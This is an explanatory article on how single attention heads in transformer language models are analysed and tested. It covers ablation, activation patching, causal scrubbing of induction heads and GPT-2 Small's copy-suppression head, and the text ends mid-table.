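# Why a single attention head in a language model can be hard to explain

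## What an attention head computes and how an explanation of it is tested

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It copies information from earlier points in a text to the point where the model is predicting what comes next. A large model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, and each acquires its function during training rather than being programmed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the workings of neural networks in steps a person can follow, have spent years trying to describe what individual heads do, ideally in one line, such as "this head copies names". Some of these descriptions have held up well under experiment. Others covered only part of what the head did, or were accurate only for the kind of sentence the researchers had used. To judge a description,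 a reader needs to know what a head calculates and which experiments can test a claim about it.

### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that researchers have studied more than most, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one may take several. "Colosseum" takes four in the Llama model that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses as its example. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and then refines that vector layer by layer.

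Each layer refines the vector at a position by calculating something from it and adding the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this view the basis of most later work on heads. An addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite.

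A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads run in parallel and are the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. The MLP processes each position separately. Its units, called neurons, each measure how well the residual stream matches a learned pattern and add a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match.

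After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for each head and each MLP, setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector. A head's term is its direct contribution to a token's logit. Researchers often look at the difference between two logits, such as those of the right answer and a plausible wrong one, because anything that raises both equally cancels out. Logits are also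 a steadier measure than probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

### One head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. To update position *i*, it multiplies the residual stream at that position by W_Q, which gives a short vector called the query. It multiplies the stream at position *i* and at every earlier position by W_K, which gives one key for each. It scores each of these positions by the dot product of the query and that position's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It doesn't score later positions, because the model must predict each token using only the text before it.

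The head divides the scores by the square root of *d_k*, the length of the query (often 64 or 128), and puts them through softmax. The results are the attention weights, and they sum to one. Meanwhile W_V turns the stream at each position into a value. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by W_O to bring it back to full length, and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. With *x* for the residual stream, the whole calculation is:

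$$a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. The text "Anna smiled and" has three tokens, and one head helps the model choose between "she" and "he" as the next word. The head uses vectors of length four, so it divides its scores by 2. Its query at "and" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

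| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Effect of its value on "she" | Effect of its value on "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | +3 | 0 |
| smiled | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | +1 |
| and | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The weights come from applying softmax to the scores 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the first weight is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The last two columns show what each token's value would add to the logits of "she" and "he", after W_O and the unembedding, if the head put all its weight on that token. With the actual weights, the head adds 0.67 × 3, about 2.0, to the logit of "she" and 0.24 × 1 to that of "he", for a net push of about 1.8 towards "she".

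### Where a head attends and what it writes

In the formula, W_Q and W_K appear only in the attention weights, and W_V and W_O appear only in what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separate circuits. The QK circuit, the product of the query and key matrices, determines how strongly the head attends from the current position to an earlier one. The OV circuit, the product of the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes from the attended position. If one records the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the head's output in the second run is a linear function of its input.

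In the example, the QK circuit directs attention from "and" to a name, and the OV circuit raises the logit of "she" if the name is a woman's. Another head could have the same QK circuit but an OV circuit that raises or lowers the logit of "Anna" itself.

The separation also restricts what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head writes after attending to "keep" does not depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". It must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and other parts of the model have to correct these errors.

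Much of what heads write does not directly affect the prediction of the next token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes OV circuits as maps between features, which are properties of the text that correspond to directions in the residual stream (researchers look for them with separately trained networks called sparse autoencoders). A copying head maps "this token is X" to "predict X". A previous-token head maps "this token is X" to "the token before was X" and writes that information at the next position, where a head in a later layer can match against it. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, rely on this information. The previous-token head's function is then hard to state without mentioning the later head that uses its output.

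### Heads with nothing to do

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something. In a text without names, the head in the example would still spread its full weight over the available tokens and add their values to the stream, whether or not they helped.

Trained models commonly get around this by putting the spare weight on the first token, which is often a special marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes first tokens that often take more than half of all attention in every layer but the bottom two. The first position suits this role because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore never brings anything new into its vector. *When Attention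 Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it a high score almost regardless of content. It also finds that the token's values are small, so a large weight on them adds little to the stream.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B as an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the opening marker, which has the smallest value vector. They call the second state an approximate "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They also argue that deep models need many heads to idle in this way, because constant mixing would make the vectors at different positions too alike.

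Heavy attention to the first token, the sink, is a reason to suspect that a head is idle, but the head's output still needs checking. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, cites an analysis according to which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and affects what the model produces.

### Why a picture of attention is not yet an explanation

Drawings that show attention weights as lines between words often look sensible, but they leave out each token's value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution by multiplying its weight by the length of its transformed vector. In an invented example, a token with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, and a token with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. The drawing would show a thick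 line to the first token and a faint one to the second, even though the second contributes more.

Length doesn't show what a head does either, because a head that promotes "Anna" and a head that suppresses it would produce the same drawing. The drawing also doesn't show why the head attended to "Anna", which might be because she is a person, because her name has a capital letter, or because it is at the start of the sentence. A later layer may also not use the head's output, or may cancel it.

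*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the long debate about attention as explanation and draws from it a distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model. An attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful. Attention-based explanations can also be made deliberately deceptive, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites work in which researchers manipulated them. Plots of attention patterns are still a good source of hypotheses, but testing a hypothesis requires intervening in the model.

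### Removing or replacing what a head writes

The basic intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace the head's output with something uninformative, run the rest of the model, and see what changes. They must choose what counts as uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on one different prompt.

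Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different parts of a head's output. A head may add much the same vector whatever the text, and later layers will have adjusted to it during training. Zero ablation removes that constant vector along with everything else, which can push the model into states it never normally enters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the prompts.

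The invented head shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. On "Anna smiled and" it pushes 1.8 towards "she". Suppose that it pushes 1.8 towards "he" after a man's name, and that three quarters of the prompts in the averaging set have men's names. Zero ablation removes the push towards "she", a change of 1.8. Mean ablation replaces it with the average output, a push of 0.9 towards "he", so the change is 2.7. Resampling from "Peter smiled and" replaces it with a push of 1.8 towards "he", so the change is 3.6, and the same head appears twice as important as it did under zero ablation.

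Those sums also assume that the rest of the model does not react to the ablation, but it often does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until researchers ablate the head that normally does the job, and then partly compensate for its loss. A small drop after ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was idle.

Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same operation. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's example of "The Louvre is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the destination. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the destination and replaces one activation, such as the output of one head, with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises against that of "Rome", that activation carried information about which landmark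 the prompt named. Repeating this for every head shows where the information travels.

The results of patching depend on which two prompts are compared. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that register the prompt's language, and might not affect the model's recall of the city. Patching does not reveal components that handle what the two prompts have in common.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from an altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary, in which case the behaviour breaks. Copying from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply an answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, breaking either one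 removes it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

Terminology varies between papers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, reserve "ablation" for removing a component and "patching" for replacing its activation, while Miller and colleagues use "activation patching" and "resample ablation" interchangeably.

The logit lens, from the blog post *interpreting GPT*, reads a model's internal vectors without changing them. It applies the model's final unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the tokens the vector would favour if processing stopped there. This can work because all layers add to the same stream, so middle vectors tend to use much the same coordinates as the final one. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model reads about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens applied to the layer 20 vector at "Tower" ranks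 "France" first and "Paris" third. Researchers also apply the lens to a single head's output to see which tokens the head promotes or suppresses. The method misses anything that does not look like a prediction, such as the information that a previous-token head leaves behind, and a token that ranks high halfway through may have no influence on the answer. Lincroft and colleagues therefore pair the lens with patching. When they copy the "Tower" vector into a prompt about the Colosseum, the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

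### How much of the effect an explanation recovers

Finding that a head matters is easier than showing that a description of it is right. The usual way to test a description is to keep only what it covers and ablate everything else. If a head is described as attending to names and affecting pronouns, for example, the test might keep that attention and that effect and replace the rest of the head's output with an average. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour, and testing one means ablating all the components outside the set. The effect recovered is the share of the original effect that survives the ablation.

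Miller and colleagues describe a common way to calculate how much of a model's effect a circuit recovers, which is to divide the logit difference between the right and wrong answers in the ablated model by the same difference in the intact model, and multiply by 100. If the difference is 4 in the intact model and 3 with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 75%. But the difference might still be 2 with everything ablated, perhaps because the right answer is a more common word. Measured from that baseline, the circuit recovers 1 of the remaining 2, or 50%. A percentage recovered is therefore hard to interpret without its formula, and different studies seldom use the same one.

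The score also depends on the type of ablation. Mean ablation supplies the constant part of the ablated components' outputs, so the circuit has less to compute than it would under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that such scores partly measure the experimenter's method, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also warns that changing the method or the metric can change the interpretation.

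A score near 100% can also mislead. An average over prompts can hide overshooting on some and failure on others. Some heads also work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may match or beat the full model while omitting part of the mechanism. One remedy is to measure KL divergence, which compares the circuit's whole probability distribution over next tokens with the full model's and counts any difference, even an improvement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it alongside other checks. One check removes the circuit from the model, after which accuracy should fall close to zero. Another measures the circuit's size as a share of all the connections in the model, because a circuit that includes the entire network would recover the model's full performance without explaining it.

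### Algorithms and bags of heuristics

A high score also doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. An algorithm is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range, and people who reverse-engineer models often hope to find one. A heuristic is a partial rule that pushes the model towards the right answer on some inputs but is not correct on all of them. In a "bag of heuristics", a phrase from the subtitle of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), many such rules each add a little to the scores of the answers they favour, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

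Take 34 + 25, with invented rules. The school procedure adds the units, carries if necessary and adds the tens. A bag of heuristics might contain these:

- If the first number is in the thirties and the second in the twenties, add 2 to the score of every answer from 50 to 59.
- If the units digits are 4 and 5, add 2 to every answer ending in 9.
- If one number is odd and the other even, add 1 to every odd answer.

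The answer 59 gets 5 points and no other answer gets more than 3, so the model is right, though none of its rules performs addition. For 38 + 27, suppose the corresponding rule is that 8 and 7 favour answers ending in 5. The answer 55 gets 5 points and the correct answer, 65, gets only 3. The model therefore answers 55, whereas the procedure taught in school would carry the one and give 65.

A bag of heuristics with enough overlapping rules can be right nearly all the time, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish it from the school procedure. The two differ in their mistakes, as the missing ten shows, and in how they respond to ablation. If the carrying step is removed, the school procedure fails on every sum that needs a carry, whereas a bag that loses one heuristic drops only a few points in accuracy on the sums where that rule applied. It often still gets those sums right.

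### Four ways a one-line description can fail

Suppose researchers describe the invented head as "it finds the name and predicts the matching pronoun". This description could be a poor account of the head even if it recovers most of the head's effect on a few hundred test sentences like "Anna smiled and".

The head may do unrelated jobs in different contexts, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. For example, it might also match brackets in computer code, which no one would discover by studying only sentences about people. The description would then be true of one job but omit the others.

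A job may also be spread over several heads, which is called attention superposition. No single head then shows the whole behaviour, and each head's attention pattern may look vague or incomplete on its own. Ablation is misleading here as well. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same work, removing either has little effect while removing both has a large one, so ablating one head at a time would make both seem unimportant.

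The behaviour may also be a sum of partial rules. The head might respond to names ending in "a", to titles such as "Mrs" and to an earlier "her", without any part of the model determining whether Anna is a woman. These rules would agree with the one-line description on nearly every prompt, but could differ from it on a sentence about an Italian man called Luca, because his name ends in "a".

Finally, the description may hold only on the prompts studied. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the prompts used to obtain them. If every prompt has the form "Anna smiled and", the name is always the first word, so a head that attends to names and a head that attends to the first word would give the same results. A prompt such as "Yesterday Anna smiled and" would distinguish them.

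## Induction heads in a two-layer model

Induction heads continue repeated text. If a passage mentions a name once and later starts to repeat it, an induction head raises the logit of the token that came next the first time. The textbook account of these heads describes both their wiring and their behaviour, so researchers can test it part by part. Redwood Research tested it on a two-layer model in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), and the account recovered 35% of what the model's induction heads contributed.

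### How the textbook account completes "Dursley"

The first Harry Potter novel opens with Mr. Dursley and soon mentions Mrs. Dursley. The two-layer model splits the surname into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". After "Mrs. Durs", the correct next token is "ley", which the model can predict from the earlier "Dursley".

The account involves two heads, one in each layer. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to the preceding token, "urs", and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at "ley". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms its query from the current token. This query matches the key at the first "ley", which contains the identity of the preceding token, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

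Without the earlier head's mark, the induction head could match "urs" only with the earlier "urs", and copying from there would predict "urs" again. Elhage and colleagues, who published this account in 2021 in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, call this arrangement K-composition because the later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

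To test the account, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though they could not rely on which words usually go together. The weights were also consistent with the account, since the matrix that compares queries with keys mostly matched each token with itself, and the OV circuit mostly copied. Elhage and colleagues found no significant contribution from first-layer heads to the induction heads' queries or values, although according to a later correction, a software bug had introduced an error into the diagram of these connections. They also warned that the wiring can be more complicated, because some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back than one token, presumably so that a longer stretch of text can match.

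Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are a major source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences. Such a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the "current and/or recent tokens" and raises that token's logit. A head can meet this definition without using the mechanism described in the textbook account.

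### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis about a model into a rule for which activations researchers may swap. Suppose a small network takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one part of it checks whether the first number is above 3. That part's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. If the hypothesis gives another part no role, that part's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

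The method makes all the permitted swaps at once, using randomly chosen replacement inputs, and applies the same rule to whatever feeds into each part. The researchers then measure the loss, a penalty that is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the hypothesis is accurate, the loss should hardly change. If the hypothesis leaves out a route that carries important information, the swaps destroy that information and the loss rises.

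These swaps are a form of resample ablation. Redwood Research preferred them to zeros or averages because it wanted to test whether an activation carries information relevant to the task, not whether the model would work equally well with the component deleted. An activation from another text has a normal size and variation, but no connection with the right answer.

In the textbook account of the "Dursley" example, the induction head's query depends only on the current token. The researchers can therefore keep the vector for "urs" and replace everything the first-layer heads added to it with what they added at the same position in an unrelated article. If the account is right, the head should still find "ley".

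### The 35% result and its refinements

The model in the Redwood Research test has eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head of the first layer. The team used attention plots to identify 0.0 as a previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They measured the loss on web text, at tokens after which copying from earlier in the text tends to help. They did not check whether copying would give the right answer in each passage, so a good hypothesis had to explain when the model copies as well as how.

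The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these positions. When the team replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on other texts, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is the effect to explain, and each score is the share of it that a hypothesis recovers. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The team first tested the three parts of the textbook account separately. Values built only from the token itself recovered 90%. Keys built only from the previous-token head, restricted to the token directly before, recovered 79%. Queries built only from the current token recovered 51%. With all three restrictions, the score was 35%, roughly the product of the three separate scores. This did not surprise the team, and some of the researchers who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had guessed a similar figure. The team then loosened the restrictions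 step by step.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1: add the usual attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2: match on three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3: leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4: replace "untouched" with a specific claim about three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
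| Refinement 5: add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The rise to 62% came from accounting for a side effect of how first-layer heads behave. Many of them put a good deal of attention on the current token whatever the text is about, which adds a transformed copy of that token to the stream. Second-layer heads can learn to read this copy along with the original. The textbook account leaves out these copies, so scrubbing had scrambled them. The team preserved them, along with copies of the previous token on the key side. They still took the attention weights from another text, so that only each head's usual attention counted.

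Matching on more than one token brought the score to 76%. In "Mrs. Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier passage, which is better evidence of a repeat than "urs" alone. The team let queries and keys depend on the three most recent tokens, the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect.

Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 caused the next problem. They tend to attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one article, for example, head 0.2 also attended to all the earlier copies. In the first layer of this model, every copy of a word supplies the same value, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. Attention weights from another text ruin that output because they direct the head to positions that hold different words. The score reached 91% when the team left these three heads and the previous-token head untouched in computing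 the queries and keys.

They were less happy with this version, because leaving a head untouched doesn't test any explanation of what it does. A hypothesis that left the whole model untouched would score 100% and explain nothing. So instead of leaving the three heads untouched, they tested the claim that each writes what it would write if it attended only to the current token. They kept that predicted output in the queries and scrambled the rest. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%, which is good evidence for the claim. The total fell to 86%, mainly because they returned to the stricter rule for the keys, using attention weights from another text.

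Part of the remaining error came from the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. For example, in "I've" it attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I", and after "a" it often attends two tokens back. A crude rule separating typical from atypical positions raised the total to 89%, though the team considered the rule partly wrong.

These refinements kept the core of the textbook account, in which a match with earlier text directs attention to the token after the match, and the head copies that token. They changed what counts as a match and which first-layer heads supply the information for it. Copying was the most accurate part of the account from the start, but the short description of what determines where the head attends left out a great deal.

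### What an average loss can hide

All these scores compare average losses, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a model that adds up a list of numbers and always answers 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list. Half of the swaps change nothing. The rest either replace 1 with −1, which makes the answer correct, or replace −1 with 1, which makes it 4 too high. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, and the post recommends checking the loss on individual examples.

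Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied a two-layer model of the same design. They prevented such cancellation by averaging the size of the change in loss at each token, ignoring its direction. By this measure, the textbook account explained 28.2%. Adding the first-layer heads' copies of the current and previous tokens raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%. They tested on all tokens of ordinary web text, a wider set than Redwood's, so cancellation may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

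Checking individual tokens also revealed a behavior that the earlier hypotheses had missed. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the scrubbed model did worse than the original on repeats of tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots". When it parrots, it attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever the current token is, and raises their logits. The three-token hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained in passages where induction helps, and more than half in passages where repeating any earlier token helps. Letting head 1.5 use the attended token in its keys, as parroting requires, brought the share of the effect explained on the full data to 73.5%.

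Even with a better average, scrubbing, like patching, could not separate two properties that always occur together in the test data. It also could not distinguish two procedures that give the same outputs, such as two ways of sorting a list, unless the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps.

Researchers also disagree about what a middling score means. In early 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, admitted in its comments to being unsure whether such a score indicates an explanation that is basically wrong or one that is mostly right but misses minor factors. In a later review of the work, Shlegeris wrote that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". A reader worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit. The reply, in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, was that a hypothesis implies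 that the swaps it permits will do no harm, so if they do, part of it is false. That is a fair objection to the textbook account as a complete mechanism, but the account could still be an approximation, and the refinements indicate where it fails.

### Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small

The matching rule can also differ between induction heads in the same model. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that 5.1 mostly needs a match of two or more tokens, which they call long-prefix induction, while 5.5 mostly works with a match of one.

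Suppose a text contains "the green door". If "the green" appears again later, two tokens match, and both heads should attend to "door". If "a green" appears instead, only one token matches, so head 5.5 should attend to "door" and head 5.1 mostly should not.

The idea came from sparse autoencoder features that fire when a particular token should come next by induction. For each head, one such feature predicted a hyphen. In the strongest example for head 5.1, the four tokens before the hyphen matched the earlier passage, while in the strongest example for head 5.5 only one did. A handful of examples from a separately trained network could be misleading, so Kissane and colleagues then tested the heads directly.

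The researchers generated random sequences with matches of different lengths. When the match grew from one token to two, head 5.1's attention to the right token rose sharply, and so did its direct contribution to that token's logit. Head 5.5's contribution stayed fairly constant. The researchers then took passages of ordinary text with longer matches and altered them so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the induction target fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while head 5.5's was still about 0.45. GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, showed signs of the same division.

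A common test for induction heads would miss this difference. It repeats a long random sequence and measures how much a head attends to the token that comes next in the first copy. From the second token of the repeat onwards, at least two tokens match, so 5.1 and 5.5 can both score well. The test shows that a head continues repeated text, but it provides little evidence about the shortest match the head needs.

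### Variety in larger models

In a larger model, sensitivity to the length of the match is common. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. In 107 of them, a token that followed a one-token match received at least three times the attention usual at that distance. As the match lengthened, attention rose substantially in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and fell in one. The strength of the effect varied widely. One head in layer 18 gave such tokens about 21 times the usual attention after a one-token match and 176 times after a two-token match, while a head in layer 22 gave them 3.2 and 7.8 times.

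Some of the same heads choose well among earlier occurrences of a token even when the tokens before it don't match. After "to pay the", they attended back to "to tell the" in a chariot scene and helped to predict "coach", the word that had followed there. Oskin compared a group of such heads with a rule that always picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' choice yielded a prediction, that prediction was right and the rule's was wrong. In nearly four fifths of those cases, no tokens before the chosen word matched. The heads seem to use the content of the passage as well as exact repetition. But Oskin did not ablate any of these heads, so the evidence shows where they attend and what could be copied from there, not their causal effect on the model's output.

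Having many induction heads also makes each one harder to assess by removing it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in the sequence. All eight heads in its second layer developed some induction behaviour. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and ablating any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off. Three previous-token heads in the first layer fed several induction heads, so there was no single pair like the one in the "Dursley" example.

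The number of induction heads depends partly on what else in the model can copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads that scored above a fixed threshold for induction. Models with a separate copying component had four such heads and reproduced repeated random sequences better.

Induction heads still matter as a group. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied sequences in which one token can have several successors, much as "New" may precede "York" or another word. Setting the outputs of all the induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance, but removing the same number of randomly chosen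 other heads did little harm, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the damage.

A head can also attend to the right token without copying it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a score based only on how well a head matched the earlier text was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that also covered what the head writes. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching in an ordinary model lowered the logit of the correct token. In a model trained so that copying brought no benefit, six of the top ten did. These heads attend like induction heads, but their OV circuits have the opposite effect, as in copy suppression.

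## The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) lowers the logits of words that have already occurred in the text. In *Copy Suppression* (2024), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues argue that this is the head's main role across the full range of GPT-2's training text, not only in one kind of sentence. When they removed everything else the head did, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. They knew of no earlier work that explained the main role of any component of a large language model so broadly.

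### How the head lowers "love"

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Earlier layers often predict that a word will recur, and here they raise the logit of "love". L10H7 forms its query at "and" from the residual stream, which contains this prediction. The query matches the key at "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and other words.

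L10H7's query depends on the token the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head's query depends mostly on the current token and the ones just before it. L10H7 can therefore suppress a word only if earlier layers favour it and it already appears in the text.

McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary web text. In a passage about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the earlier layers predicted "Adobe" again instead of "passwords", and L10H7 weakened that prediction. To see how typical this was, they measured the head's effect by replacing its output with its average, then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the effect was greatest. These predictions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model.

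In 80% of the sample, a word from the text met three criteria. The logit lens, applied to the head's input, ranked the word among the ten most likely next tokens. The word was also one of the two the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

### What the weights show

That sample came from the places where the head matters most, so it could make the head's behavior look more consistent than it is. McDougall and colleagues also checked the head's weights directly, which doesn't depend on a choice of text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. The attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%.

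Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to, sometimes more than that word itself. In one passage it attended to "Wrap" and suppressed "wrapping" most.

To test the head's attention, McDougall and colleagues took the vector that stands for a confident prediction of one token, used it as the input to the head's query, and scored the resulting query against the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key got the highest score.

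GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so a head that only matches similar vectors might also pass this test. The researchers therefore repeated the test with queries that represented the current token instead of a predicted one. The match was much weaker, which is good evidence that L10H7 responds to predictions.

Both calculations still use one clean vector at a time, whereas the residual stream in a real passage mixes many signals. The weights alone can't show how much of the head's behaviour on real text is copy suppression.

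### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To measure that share, McDougall and colleagues restricted both the head's output and its attention while the model ran on web text. They split the output into contributions from each attended token and kept only the part of each contribution that lowers that token's own logit. To restrict attention, they kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next, and replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages. In the "love" example, only the part that lowers the logit for "love" remains.

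They compared the model's predictions under this ablation with those of the intact model, using KL divergence. If the intact model gives token *i* the probability *p_i* and the altered model gives it *q_i*, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

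$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head averaged}}}$$

The bars stand for averages over the text. The denominator comes from replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average, so a score of 0% means the restricted head is no better than an averaged one.

Here is a case with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Intact model | Only copy suppression kept | Head averaged |
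|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| love | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
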